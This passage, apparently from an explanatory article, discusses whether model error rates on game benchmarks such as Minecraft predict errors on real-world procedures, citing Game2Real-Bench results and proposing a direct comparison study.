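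Wikis, guides and videos also cover nearly every item in games like Minecraft, while the procedure for servicing a particular industrial machine may appear in a single manual. A model's error rate on a popular game could therefore underestimate its error rate on obscure technical work.

The remedies are harder to transfer than the measurements. XENON learned to craft an iron nugget after trying at least six wrong actions, and each failure did little harm. An electrician's assistant can't safely learn wiring this way. Mistakes in games are also mostly harmless, so companies have less reason to train their models to be careful about them. A model that invents a crafting recipe without a caveat might still warn a user that a dose of medicine is uncertain, and a test on recipes alone wouldn't show this.

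No published study appears to have tested the same models on written procedures from both games and everyday life. HalluWorld comes close by using the same models in several settings. So does *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a visual reasoning test that gave 25 models 1,000 questions about toy games and 400 about real images and videos, including furniture assembly. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.935.

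That is high, but the models ranged from two billion weights to the largest commercial systems, and almost any two tests will rank such a wide range of models similarly. Among the best models, game scores predicted real-world scores less well. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in all four categories of toy game, but Gemini did better in three of the four real-world categories. The researchers also showed four models a solved game question before each real-world question. This helped several of them with questions about constraints, but made all four worse at noticing fine visual detail.

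A direct comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask the same models for Minecraft plans and household plans of similar length, and have one model judge grade both against written references. They could then run the Minecraft plans in a simulator to see which failures the judge missed and which correct plans it rejected. How2Everything and StepBench could compare their judges only with people, who often disagreed with one another.
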